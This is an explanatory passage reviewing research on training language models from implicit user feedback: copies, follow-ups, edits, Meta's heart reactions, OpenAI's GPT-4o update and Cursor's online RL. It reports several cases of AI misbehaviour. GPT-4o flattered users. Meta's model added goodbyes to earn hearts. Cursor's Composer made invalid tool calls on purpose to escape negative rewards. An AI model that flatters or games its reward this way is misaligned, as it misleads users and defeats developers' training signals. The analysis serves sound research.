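Wang and colleagues, most of them at the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu or at Peking University, designed ImplicitRM to learn preferences and propensities together. It divides answers into four hidden groups, according to whether the user liked the answer and whether the user was disposed to act. Every copied answer belongs to the liked-and-active group. An uncopied answer could belong to any of the other three, and Bayes' rule gives the probabilities. If $y$ is the current estimate of the probability that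 the user liked the answer, and $t$ the current estimate of the propensity, they are as follows, with the values for the worked example alongside:

| Group, for an uncopied answer | Probability | Factual | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disliked, active | $(1-y)\,t\,/\,(1-yt)$ | 0.31 | 0.02 |
| Liked, passive | $y\,(1-t)\,/\,(1-yt)$ | 0.48 | 0.69 |
| Disliked, passive | $(1-y)(1-t)\,/\,(1-yt)$ | 0.21 | 0.30 |

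Two small networks produce $y$ and $t$ from the same summary of the prompt and response, which comes from a frozen language model. In each training step, the method computes the group probabilities from the current estimates, holds them fixed, and uses them as soft labels. An uncopied factual answer counts as 48% liked and 52% disliked for the preference network, and as 31% active and 69% passive for the propensity network. After training, the preference network serves as the reward model.

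The researchers prove that the preference loss is unbiased if the estimated group probabilities equal the true ones. Unbiased means that on average the loss equals what a developer would compute from the users' true preferences.

Their experiments used three public datasets with explicit ratings: HelpSteer (helpfulness), UltraFeedback (overall quality, as rated by GPT-4) and PKU-SafeRLHF (severity of harm). They split each set of ratings at the median into liked and disliked, then simulated users copying responses. The test sets kept the true labels. The next table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in those labels that the predictions explain, for the naive method, the best of 14 other baselines on each dataset, and ImplicitRM.

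| Dataset | Naive | Best other baseline | ImplicitRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

ImplicitRM improves greatly on the naive method but beats the best alternative by only three to five points. SelectMix, a baseline designed for noisy labels in general, had a lower average absolute error than ImplicitRM on two of the three datasets. The frozen model was already a reward model, which may have made the task easier, though ImplicitRM also clearly beat the naive method on PKU-SafeRLHF with ordinary Qwen3 and Llama 2 models.

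Wang and colleagues then trained two policies with the PKU-SafeRLHF reward models and had a judge model label their responses to harmful requests as safe or unsafe. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy, the share of safe responses on HarmBench was 84% with the naive reward, 91% with the best alternative and 93% with ImplicitRM. The judge was instructed to count a refusal as safe, so these scores can't show whether the policy also began to refuse harmless requests. Training on real copies probably wouldn't teach a policy to respond safely to harmful requests, because a user who asks for malware seems more likely to copy an answer that supplies it than a refusal.

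A more basic problem is that the simulation removes the selection bias ImplicitRM is supposed to correct. As the researchers describe it, a user who likes an answer always acts, while a user who dislikes it acts half the time but never produces a copy. The researchers then hide or reveal copies at random until a chosen share of liked answers has a visible one. Every liked answer therefore has the same chance of a visible copy, whatever the request, which is the condition ordinary positive-unlabeled learning assumes.

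Two results of the *ablation*, in which the researchers disabled parts of the method, are hard to interpret. Freezing the propensity network lowered $R^2$ on PKU-SafeRLHF from 0.79 to 0.65. The researchers take this as evidence that propensities vary between answers, but in this simulation they don't vary among liked answers, so the frozen network may have been stuck at a wrong value. In the other test, the researchers set the probability of the liked-and-passive group to zero. According to their formulas, this makes every uncopied answer count as disliked, exactly as in the naive method, yet $R^2$ was 0.68 against the naive method's 0.55. Unless the test differed from its description, some of ImplicitRM's advantage comes from something other than its loss, perhaps tuning.

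### Can copies separate liking from acting?

The theorem's condition is hard to meet because computing the true group probabilities requires the true preferences and propensities, which the training is meant to find.

In the worked example, training can leave wrong estimates uncorrected. Suppose the networks estimate approval of factual answers at 0.84 and the propensity at 0.5, when the true values are 0.7 and 0.6. Both pairs have a product of 0.42, which matches the copy rate. Under these estimates, an uncopied answer has a 72% chance of having been liked. The average label for the preference network is then 0.42 + 0.58 × 0.72, or 0.84, which is what it already predicted, so training doesn't correct it. The same is true of any other pair of values with a product of 0.42. If each network had just one adjustable number per type of request, and all of them started at 0.5, both networks would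 settle at the square root of the copy rate, which would put approval at 65% for factual answers and 19% for chat.

Real networks share what they learn across answers, which could rule out some of the wrong solutions, but more data of the same kind can't do so by itself. Furmańczyk, Mielniczuk and colleagues (2022), in *Double logistic regression approach to biased positive-unlabeled data*, note that the two factors generally can't be separated when only their product is observable. They prove that separation becomes possible if each factor is a logistic function, the S-shaped curve of the Bradley-Terry formula, applied to a weighted sum of the features. Even then, the data don't show which function is the preference and which is the propensity. The proof doesn't cover ImplicitRM's networks, which are more flexible, and ImplicitRM's formulas also treat the two networks symmetrically.

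The simulation was unlikely to reveal this weakness because it used the same copying propensity for all liked answers. The copy rate therefore ranks answers in the same order as the true preference, so a preference network that includes part of the propensity in its preference estimate can still rank them correctly.

One way to add the missing information is to restrict what the propensity can depend on. Bekker and Davis proposed a method in 2018 that does this. Like ImplicitRM, it alternates between guessing hidden labels and refitting two models, and it uses the same formula for the chance that an unlabeled item is positive. But its propensity model uses only a chosen subset of the features, which for an assistant might be the type of request and the user's device. Bekker and Davis also assume that for every combination of those features, some items are certain to be positive. For example,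 if every user likes a certain kind of factual answer, the copy rate for that kind is the propensity for all factual answers. They point out that without such constraints, a propensity of 1 everywhere fits the data perfectly, which gives the naive method again. ImplicitRM's propensity network uses all the inputs that its preference network uses, and Wang and colleagues did not include Bekker and Davis's method among their baselines.

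Another option is to randomize the display. Search engines sometimes swap two results at random, so the same page appears in both positions and any difference in its clicks must come from position. *Identifiability Matters* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives the exact condition for this to work. In a graph where each point is a display condition and two points are linked if some item appeared under both, clicks determine relevance, up to a common scale, if and only if the graph is connected.

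An assistant's developer could show the copy button to a random half of users and hide it in a menu for the rest. If the copy rate for factual answers falls from 42% to 21%, hiding the button halves the propensity. The experiment does not determine the propensities themselves, because 0.6 and 0.3 with 70% approval fit these rates, and so do 0.84 and 0.42 with 50% approval. The developer also cannot randomize the type of request, because no answer to a factual question also appears as small talk. Chen and colleagues show that if every item has its own display condition, a model can assign all items the same relevance and still fit every click. An assistant's logs are close to this case when the propensity depends on the whole text, because the assistant writes most answers only once.

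Similar answers can partly substitute for identical ones. In *Unidentified and Confounded?*, Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025) study a related click model that adds scores for relevance and position instead of multiplying probabilities. They prove that the model can approximately separate relevance from position, up to a constant, if items with similar features appear in different positions and the relevance score changes smoothly with those features. They warn that similar items appear in different positions less often as the number of features grows, and that deep networks can give very different scores to nearly identical items. Both warnings seem to apply to a network whose input is a language model's vector representation of a text, which typically has thousands of dimensions.

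A small set of explicit labels would fix the scale separately for each type of request, which randomized display can't do. Suppose the developer gets honest verdicts on 100 random chat answers, and 70 are positive. Dividing the copy rate of 3.5% by 70% gives a propensity of 0.05. The sampling error on the 70% is about 9 percentage points either way, which puts the propensity between roughly 0.044 and 0.057. The developer can then use copies for volume and the labels to set the scale. This corrects only the average for each type of request, so the developer would need more labels to separate scripts from explanations.

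The sample also has to be random. If the developer asks users for verdicts and only some reply, those verdicts have their own selection bias. Paid raters would judge every answer in the sample, but often only on how plausible it seems. Users sometimes supply the missing negatives unasked, in follow-up messages and edits that show what was wrong.

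## Follow-up messages and edits as training signals

A thumbs-down shows a developer only that an answer disappointed someone. A follow-up message such as "Could you label the y-axis?" also shows what the answer lacked, and a user who edits a draft supplies the better version too. But users write these messages to get their own work done, so a developer has to work out which of them are complaints.

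### How often users say what was wrong

Much of the research uses two public collections. WildChat contains over a million conversations with ChatGPT models, and LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from a site where people compare chatbots. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labeled every user message after the first in just over 100 of these conversations. They counted a message as negative feedback if the user rephrased the request, said the answer was wrong, or asked for something it had left out. In WildChat, 30 of 34 second messages contained feedback, as did 85 of 86 messages from the fifth onward. The counts for LMSYS were 43 of 74 and 24 of 25. However, these conversations came from an earlier collection of labeled feedback, which makes feedback look more common than it is. Praise was rare in both collections.

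Other counts are much lower. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a study from Meta, used GPT-4o to classify WildChat messages. Of the user messages after the first in each conversation, about 36% asked for another attempt and gave some feedback, and under 2% were praise. *ThoughtTrace* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected conversations with 20 mostly newer models and found that only 2.9% of user messages retried or revised an earlier request, while 57% extended or built on one.

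Better models may explain part of this drop, but the definitions also differ. The two 2025 studies count "Could you provide more details?" as negative feedback, but it could easily count as an extension in ThoughtTrace. In *SWE-chat*, a study of almost 18,000 sessions with coding agents, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) still found that users pushed back in 45.7% of turns.

A user who changes their mind is easy to mistake for a dissatisfied one. If someone asks for a Python script, gets a good one and then wants it in Rust, the first answer wasn't wrong. Baumann and colleagues classified users as "mind changers" in 4.6% of the sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the code, and in 8.0% of other sessions. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) addresses a similar problem in its labeling instructions, which count a question that doubts one of the agent's choices as pushback, but not a message that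 adds information the agent could not have had.

### Training on a label

The simplest method is to classify each follow-up as positive or negative and use the label as the reward for the answer before it. There is some evidence that users complain less when the work is better. In *SWE-Together* (2026), coding agents that performed better received fewer corrections from simulated users. The code editor Cursor treats dissatisfied follow-ups from real users as a sign of failure.

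Liu and colleagues tried the method with KTO, which is related to DPO but needs only a good or bad label on each answer. They tested the trained models on MT-Bench, 80 short questions written by researchers, and on WildBench, which has longer and harder requests from real users. The gains were inconsistent. Vicuna-7B, an open model from 2023, barely changed on MT-Bench, and its WildBench score fell from 26.0 to 21.3 with LMSYS data and to 24.3 with WildChat data. Mistral-7B, which started from much lower scores, mostly improved.

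The labels were poor. In full conversations, GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. Even correct positive labels can be harmful, because some users praised a model for answering a request it should have refused. In both datasets, the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average.

### Rewriting the answer

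Reducing a follow-up message to a label discards what the user said. Jin and colleagues at Meta used the content of the message by having a model revise the disappointing answer in light of it. They then trained with DPO, using the revision as the chosen response and the original as the rejected one. During training, the policy's input is the conversation up to the original answer and a summary of the user's past preferences. It doesn't include the follow-up, so the policy has to learn to give the better answer on the first try.

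Training Llama 3.1 8B on WildChat raised its win rate against ChatGPT's original answers from 32.5% to 52.0%, as scored by a judge model. In a control experiment, the model rewrote its answers without access to the original answer or the follow-up, and the win rate still reached 46.3%. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, the score rose from 21.3 to 51.2 with the users' follow-ups and to 50.0 without them.

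Most of the improvement therefore came from other parts of the procedure. One was a quality filter, in which a reward model that also read the summary of the user's preferences scored the original and the rewrite, and the researchers discarded any rewrite that scored lower. Without this filter, the gain on the user-based test was 2.5 points instead of 23.4. The researchers say the raw data included harmful feedback and feedback that contradicted the user's earlier requests.

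The filter is also the main protection against users who are wrong. If a user insists that the capital of Australia is Sydney, a compliant model will replace a correct answer with a false one, and DPO will then train the policy to prefer the false one unless the filter removes the example. In a separate experiment, complaints from simulated users about mathematical solutions raised average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%, but these complaints pointed to errors that human annotators had already found.

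Satisfied users create a different problem because they rarely say anything. Suppose 100 users get a short answer, 80 are content and move on, and 20 ask for more detail. Every rewrite then favors a longer answer, although most users didn't want one. (This is the selection bias of copy buttons in another form.)

Dissatisfied users are often silent too. ThoughtTrace's 1,058 paid participants privately noted their reactions as they chatted. About 72% of these notes were approving. The notes revealed about 1,000 cases of dissatisfaction, while the messages revealed 450. Rewrites based on the notes raised a small Qwen model's Arena-Hard score from 22.5 to 48.1, compared with 43.6 for rewrites based on messages. The notes also supplied more than twice as many cases, so this comparison doesn't show that a private note is more informative than a message.

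Liu and colleagues found that using the content of complaints can do harm. They had GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model than most of those in the logs, write new answers to prompts that had led to complaints. It wrote one set from the prompts alone and another from the prompts, the original answers and the complaints. They then fine-tuned older models on each set.

| Logs | Model trained | MT-Bench, prompt alone | MT-Bench, with complaint | WildBench, prompt alone | WildBench, with complaint |
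|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS | Vicuna-7B | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| LMSYS | Mistral-7B | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| WildChat | Vicuna-7B | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| WildChat | Mistral-7B | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

The complaint helped in three of four cases on MT-Bench and hurt in all four on WildBench. Liu and colleagues offer two explanations. Targeted corrections may help only with easier tasks, and MT-Bench prompts average 92 tokens against 499 for WildBench. Alternatively, the training may teach a model to guess at unstated wishes, which is unhelpful when the request already states everything the user wants.

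The second explanation seems more convincing, because the rewritten answers fitted the original prompts badly. When a reward model was given only the original WildChat prompt, it scored the complaint-based answer higher than the one generated from the prompt alone in just 9% of cases. When it was also given the complaint, the figure was still only 44%. A model fine-tuned on such answers learns to satisfy demands that its prompt doesn't contain.

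### Comparing the model with and without the follow-up

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use neither labels nor rewrites. Their method relies on the fact that a model can often correct its answer once the complaint is in its input. It computes the model's probabilities for the existing answer twice: once with the conversation $x$ as the prompt, and once with the user's next message $o$ added as a guide. For each token $y_i$, with $y_{<i}$ standing for the tokens before it, the signal is

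$$A_i = \log\frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

Training makes tokens with a positive $A_i$ likelier and tokens with a negative $A_i$ less likely. On average, this has the same effect as minimizing the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<i}) \,\|\, \bar\pi(\cdot \mid x, o, y_{<i})\big)$$

The bar means that training holds the informed version fixed and updates only the uninformed version. The method is called *self-distillation* because the same model is both teacher and student.

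In one of the researchers' examples, a user writes "Answer with YES or NO: Is water wet?" The assistant answers "YES, water is wet." and the user objects, "I said YES or NO only." Suppose the model's probabilities right after "YES" are these:

| Next token | Without the follow-up | With the follow-up | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comma | 0.60 | 0.03 | −3.00 |
| End of the answer | 0.30 | 0.95 | +1.15 |
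| Anything else | 0.10 | 0.02 | −1.61 |

The assistant wrote the comma, so $A_i$ is −3.00 and training makes the comma less likely. The loss at this point is 0.60 × 3.00 − 0.30 × 1.15 + 0.10 × 1.61, or about 1.6. The word "YES" would contribute very little, since the objection hardly changes its probability. The signal therefore falls on the part of the answer the user objected to. If the user had changed the subject and asked for 27 × 4, the probabilities would barely have changed. In the researchers' examples, unrelated follow-ups gave values close to zero, so the method does not need a separate complaint detector.

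Kleine Buening and colleagues also give a theoretical argument that the method implicitly maximizes the user's hidden reward. They assume users choose a message $o$ with probability proportional to $p(o \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y,o)}$, and that the model updates on the message by Bayes' rule. The average signal for a whole answer is then $r(x,y) - \log Z(x,y)$. This $Z$ depends on the answer, unlike the $Z(x)$ that cancels in DPO. If one answer is better than another by the same amount whatever the user says next, $r$ and $\log Z$ rise equally and both answers get the same signal. The argument therefore supports the method only weakly, and the experiments matter more.

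The researchers trained on 14,000 conversations from WildFeedback, a subset of WildChat selected for signs of feedback, and separately on 14,000 random WildChat conversations.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B | After WildFeedback | After random WildChat | Qwen3-4B | After WildFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 | 37.9 | 46.1 |
| IFEval (exact instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 | 81.9 | 83.2 |
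| Arena-Hard v2 (math and coding) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 | 9.0 | 7.8 |
| Arena-Hard v2 (creative writing) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 | 8.0 | 7.9 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 | 58.1 | 58.0 |

Two Olmo models of 7 billion parameters improved by smaller amounts, at most 1.8 points on any benchmark.

Several differences between the two experiments may explain why these models gained while Liu and colleagues' models lost ground on WildBench. WildFeedback is cleaner than logs sorted by GPT-4o-mini. This seems to matter, since the table shows that with random conversations, the larger model's gains shrank and its math and coding score fell. The Qwen3 models are also newer and better at interpreting a complaint than Vicuna or Mistral.

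The methods differ even more. Liu and colleagues trained models to imitate another model's whole answers, including any details that were there only because of the complaint. Self-distillation only adjusts the probabilities of tokens in an existing answer, and it barely changes them where the complaint is irrelevant.

The studies also made different comparisons. Liu and colleagues compared answers written with the complaint against answers written without it, while Kleine Buening and colleagues compared each model before and after training. A before-and-after test can't show how much of a gain comes from what users said. Swapping follow-ups between conversations and training again would be one way to find out. Kleine Buening and colleagues also didn't use WildBench. On the math and coding prompts, the hardest open-ended requests in their tests, results ranged from a gain of 1.5 points to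 a loss of 1.2. Both studies are compatible with the view that follow-ups help a model follow ordinary instructions but do little for hard, fully specified tasks.

Self-distillation can adapt to users who change their minds, at least when the change lasts. When a simulated user switched from preferring brief, casual answers to detailed, professional ones after 250 interactions, the policy soon reversed what it had learned. Users who are wrong remain a problem, because if the model tends to give in when someone disputes a correct answer, the informed version will too, and training will copy that behavior into the policy. Kleine Buening and colleagues also warn that the method can't distinguish well-meant feedback from attempts to steer a model toward unsafe behavior.

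Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *OpenClaw-RL* that some follow-ups, such as "thanks, looks good", show whether an answer worked but not how to change it. Their judge model scores every answer as good, bad or neutral based on the user's reaction, and writes a short hint only if the reaction contains a usable correction. The loss is a weighted sum of a reinforcement learning term for the score and a self-distillation term for the hint. They report that poor hints make training unstable, so they choose the candidate hint that least changes the model's most likely tokens. Their tests of personal assistants also used simulated users.

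### Edits as demonstrations, preferences or costs

Suppose an assistant drafts an email $y$ from the context $x$, and the user changes it to $y'$ before sending. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, analyze three ways to train on such edits.

| The edit is treated as | Training minimizes | Effect of an unedited draft |
|---|---|---|
| A demonstration | $-\log \pi(y' \mid x)$ | Counts as a model answer |
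| A preference | The DPO loss, with $y'$ chosen and $y$ rejected | None, since the two texts are the same |
| A cost | The predicted amount of editing, plus a KL penalty | Counts as a cost of zero |

The amount of editing is the number of tokens the user inserts, deletes or replaces. In the experiments, the researchers divided this number by the length of the draft. If a user deletes six words from a 40-word draft and adds four elsewhere, the result is 0.25.

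An unedited draft is ambiguous, because the user may have sent it as it was or given up on it. Only the preference loss ignores such drafts. A deletion clearly counts against the output, but it may leave no better version to imitate. Baumann and colleagues found that 59.4% of agent-written code survived into users' commits (saved versions of a project), and that users deleted about 30% outright.

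Misra and colleagues prove that each choice has its own weakness. They assume that users tend to edit toward better text, and that an edit reaches the best possible answer with probability at least $\gamma$. One round of edits then shrinks the gap between the drafts and the best possible answer to at most $1-\gamma$ of its original size. A policy that perfectly imitates the edits therefore has at most a tenth of the gap left if $\gamma$ is 0.9, but can have up to nine tenths left if $\gamma$ is 0.1, however many edits the developer collects.

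Treating edits as preferences avoids this limit, because even a half-finished edit shows which direction is better. But this approach needs drafts varied enough to distinguish good policies from bad ones. Learning a cost function works best when a simple function can predict how much people will edit and the drafts already include answers close to the ideal.

In the experiments, a Qwen3 model played the user and edited summaries and emails to fit hidden preferences, such as a question-and-answer format. A "strong" user applied all the preferences at once, and a "weak" user applied a random few. The researchers trained policies on each user's edits and then tested every policy with the strong user. The table gives the average cost, so lower is better.

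| Method | Summaries, strong | Summaries, weak | Emails, strong | Emails, weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Demonstration | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preference | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both losses added | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Switching between policies | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

As the theory predicts, imitating the weak user's edits to summaries brought almost no improvement. On the strong user's summaries, preference training did worse than no training, but it was the best method for emails. Training on the sum of the two losses gave by far the best summaries. The last method keeps all three trained policies and, during use, shifts toward the one whose outputs need the fewest edits. It never came first, but its largest gap to the best method was 0.159, about the same as the 0.161 for the summed losses. The researchers didn't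 test learning from cost because it was hard to implement, and they leave a study with people to future work.

The hidden preferences in these experiments were all matters of taste, which suits an assistant that learns from one person. If a developer pools edits from many people, one user may add the greeting that another deletes, and the policy will drift toward the taste of whoever edits most. Edit cost makes this worse because it measures the size of a change, not its importance. Changing "approved" to "rejected" is a single edit, while making a stiff email friendlier could take fifty.

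### Echo

Evidence from real users supports treating edits as demonstrations. In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained the autocomplete model of CodeBuddy, a coding assistant from Tencent. When the assistant suggests code, Echo records the text before and after the cursor. Once the user moves to another part of the file, Echo takes the code that is now between those two pieces of text. A language model trims this code to what a single suggestion should have contained, and a checker removes faulty samples. The autocomplete model then learns to produce the trimmed code directly. Some training examples have an empty target, which teaches the model when to suggest nothing.

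Over five months, the share of suggestions that Tencent's developers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. Among external users, it was 25.0% with the earlier model and 37.6% with Echo. A model can raise its acceptance rate by making fewer, safer suggestions, but the assistant's share of all code also rose, from 35.2% to 38.3% inside the company and from 36.1% to 40.6% outside it.

This is good evidence that the product improved, and the external results make it unlikely that the model had merely memorized Tencent's habits. It is weaker evidence about how much the edits contributed. The headline figures compare different months, and the team also changed how it extracted, rewrote, filtered and mixed the data during that time. There was no randomized comparison behind these figures, nor a comparison with a model trained on the same amount of recent code that wasn't written in response to suggestions.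 Dong and colleagues also acknowledge that the code a developer leaves in place may be a quick workaround, which the model would then learn to suggest to others.

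## Deployed assistants trained on user reactions

Echo learned from code that users had written, but a company can also train its assistant with a reward based on users' reactions. Meta, OpenAI and the code editor Cursor have each described doing this in a live product. In all three cases, users reacted better to the new model, but the company found that training had also encouraged behavior it didn't want.

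### Hearts at Meta

People who use Meta's AI chatbot can press and hold on a message to add a heart. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a version of Llama 3 70B to earn more of these hearts. They chose hearts because their meaning is clear, they are plentiful, and users who give them are more likely to keep using the chatbot. To check the last point, they compared new users' reactions on their first day with whether those users were still active between days 8 and 14. If a user's share of hearted messages was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user stayed were 8% higher, after controlling for how much the person used the chatbot that day. For thumbs-up the odds were 5% higher, and for thumbs-down 7% lower.

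This is weak evidence that a model that gets more hearts will keep more users. Someone who already likes the chatbot will probably both give hearts and come back. Only about 0.1% of messages get a heart, so the largest increase Meta achieved, 28%, adds 0.028 percentage points. Even if hearts did cause people to stay, that would raise the odds of staying by only about 0.02% at the rate above.

Only about 1 in 1,000 messages received a heart, so the researchers built a set of a million examples in which 10% had one. They trained a small Llama 3 model to predict the heart from the response and up to ten earlier turns. Every message without a heart counted as a negative example, so the score mixes users' preferences with their propensity to react, as a naive count of copies does. Hearts were concentrated in personal writing, recommendations and conversations where people bonded with the AI. Users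 seldom gave one to a refusal, even when refusing was right. Filtering out such cases barely helped, so Meta relied on a separate safety reward to offset the bias.

The classifier scored the message with a heart higher than the one without in 85% of pairs. The two messages usually came from different conversations, so some of this accuracy may reflect the topic rather than the quality of the reply. The classifier was poor at telling factual answers from false ones.

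Han and colleagues got a more impressive result when they used the classifier to compare whole models. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the classifier's average score on 10,000 fixed prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts when Meta tested each version on users. They suggest using the score to block releases that users would like less. However, Meta had not trained any of the ten versions to earn hearts. A classifier that ranks ordinary candidates correctly can still fail on a policy trained for thousands of steps to raise its score, because that training can exploit the classifier's errors.

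The researchers then trained three versions that differed only in the weight on hearts. Helpfulness always had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, and each reward had its own set of prompts. At each step, the policy wrote four responses and training used the best one.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Hearts from users, compared with baseline | – | +9.7% | +28% |
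| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The classifier's score rose by 18% and 33%, somewhat more than the hearts did, but the difference was within the margin of error. So the classifier predicted hearts reasonably well, even when the assistant was trained on its score.

Meta reports the loss of helpfulness as 4% and 16%. These percentages don't mean much, because the helpfulness score comes from a Bradley-Terry model and its zero point is arbitrary. Differences in score are easier to interpret. The aggressive version's drop of 0.25 corresponds to a predicted 56% chance that a labeler would prefer the baseline's reply, compared with 52% for the moderate version.

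Each version answered at least a million prompts in the live test and received roughly 1,000 hearts for the baseline, 1,100 for the moderate version and 1,280 for the aggressive one. The significance test treats every prompt as an independent trial, but one person can send dozens of prompts and may give several hearts, so the real uncertainty is larger. If the variance were 17% higher than it would be with independent trials, the 9.7% gain would no longer be statistically significant at the 5% level. The 28% gain would remain significant even if the variance were almost nine times as high.

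Most of the 28% increase in hearts probably came from a more cheerful tone. The models also said goodbye more often, and the aggressive version sometimes did so in every turn, particularly when the user's message was unclear. In the training data, users often gave a heart to close a conversation, and messages with "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. At that ratio, the additional goodbyes can explain only about 2 points of the increase. The largest gains were in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

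Han and colleagues consider the moderate version a healthy balance and report visible reward hacking only in the aggressive one. That seems generous, since the moderate version used "bye" almost three times as often as the baseline, and both trained versions generated about half as many follow-up questions. A possible remedy, which the researchers leave to future work, is to reward a predicted heart only when the helpfulness score is also high. This would reward a goodbye at the end of a conversation but not in reply to a greeting.

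### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI released its update to GPT-4o on April 24 and 25, 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and it changed the model's system prompt that night. It began restoring the previous version on Monday and finished about 24 hours later.

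OpenAI's offline tests of the update generally looked good, but none of those required for a release measured *sycophancy*, the tendency to flatter and agree too readily. In a live test, the small group of users who got the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' positive reactions, and later called this the wrong decision.

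The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* summarizes a less flattering account from a *New York Times* investigation. According to the investigation, a candidate model labeled "HH" won the live tests because users came back more often. The team responsible for the model's tone warned that it was sycophantic, but management overruled them. OpenAI's first statement on the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. But return visits are a longer-term measure than a thumbs-up, and they reportedly favored the flawed model too. They are also close to the measure Meta used to justify training on hearts.

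OpenAI says that the update's changes, including the reward from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. To illustrate how this could happen, suppose a flattering answer scores 0.5 lower than a frank one on the primary reward and 1.0 higher on the reward from ratings. If the ratings have a weight of 0.4, the flattering answer's total reward is 0.1 lower than the frank one's. At a weight of 0.6, it is 0.1 higher, and training pushes the policy toward flattery.

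The mechanism is plausible, but the update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI says only that each change "may have played a part" and that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. It also says in its first statement that it already used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to teach its models, so the April reward may have been a new use of an existing signal.

Other evidence suggests that the problem predated the update. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that OpenAI's leaders began to get puzzling emails in March from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. The version OpenAI restored also had sycophancy problems, according to The Decoder. Ordinary preference labels can reward agreement too. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026)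 cites an analysis of Anthropic's preference data in which matching the user's views was among the best predictors of what people preferred.

The most direct test would be to repeat the training without the new reward and compare the two models. A test that needs no retraining is to check whether the reward gives higher scores to answers that show the unwanted behavior. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how OpenAI did this after its models began to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. The company compared outputs for the same tasks with and without these words, and found that a reward for a "Nerdy" personality favored outputs with them in 76.2% of datasets. It then tracked how the habit spread during training to conversations without that personality. That reward did not come from users, but OpenAI's accounts of the GPT-4o update lack a similar audit of the user ratings.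 The published evidence suggests that the ratings probably contributed to the unwanted behavior, but outsiders can't tell how much.

### Cursor's training loop

Hearts and thumbs are rare, but a programmer either accepts an autocomplete suggestion or doesn't. Cursor's autocomplete model, Tab, handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain its training with a simplified reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If the user would accept a suggestion with probability $p$, the expected reward for showing it is

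$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

The policy therefore gets the most reward if it shows suggestions with more than a 25% chance of acceptance and otherwise stays silent. (The real reward also depends on the suggestion's size, among other things.)

Training uses the *policy gradient*, the direction in which to change the model's parameters $\theta$ to raise its average reward $J$:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta}\left[R(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\right]$$

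Here $s$ is the state of the user's code, $a$ is what the model does, and $R$ is the reward. The average is over the current model's actions, so after every update Cursor needs reactions to the updated model. Releasing a new version and collecting those reactions took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so users accepted about as many suggestions as before, with fewer interruptions.

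Composer, Cursor's coding agent, edits files and runs commands, so its users' reactions are harder to score. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a training cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens of interactions with the current model, converts users' reactions into rewards, updates the model, and releases the new version if it passes a set of tests. In live tests of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. Cursor gives no error margins. The agent also responded 10.3% faster, which could explain some of the drop in dissatisfied follow-ups.

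Composer also learned two exploits during training. One involved invalid tool calls, such as a malformed request to read a file. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid calls, so they could never bring a negative reward, and the model began to make such calls on purpose when it was likely to fail. Under the simplified rewards for Tab, for example, a task with a 10% chance of success has an expected reward of −0.15, which is worse than the 0 from a discarded example. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

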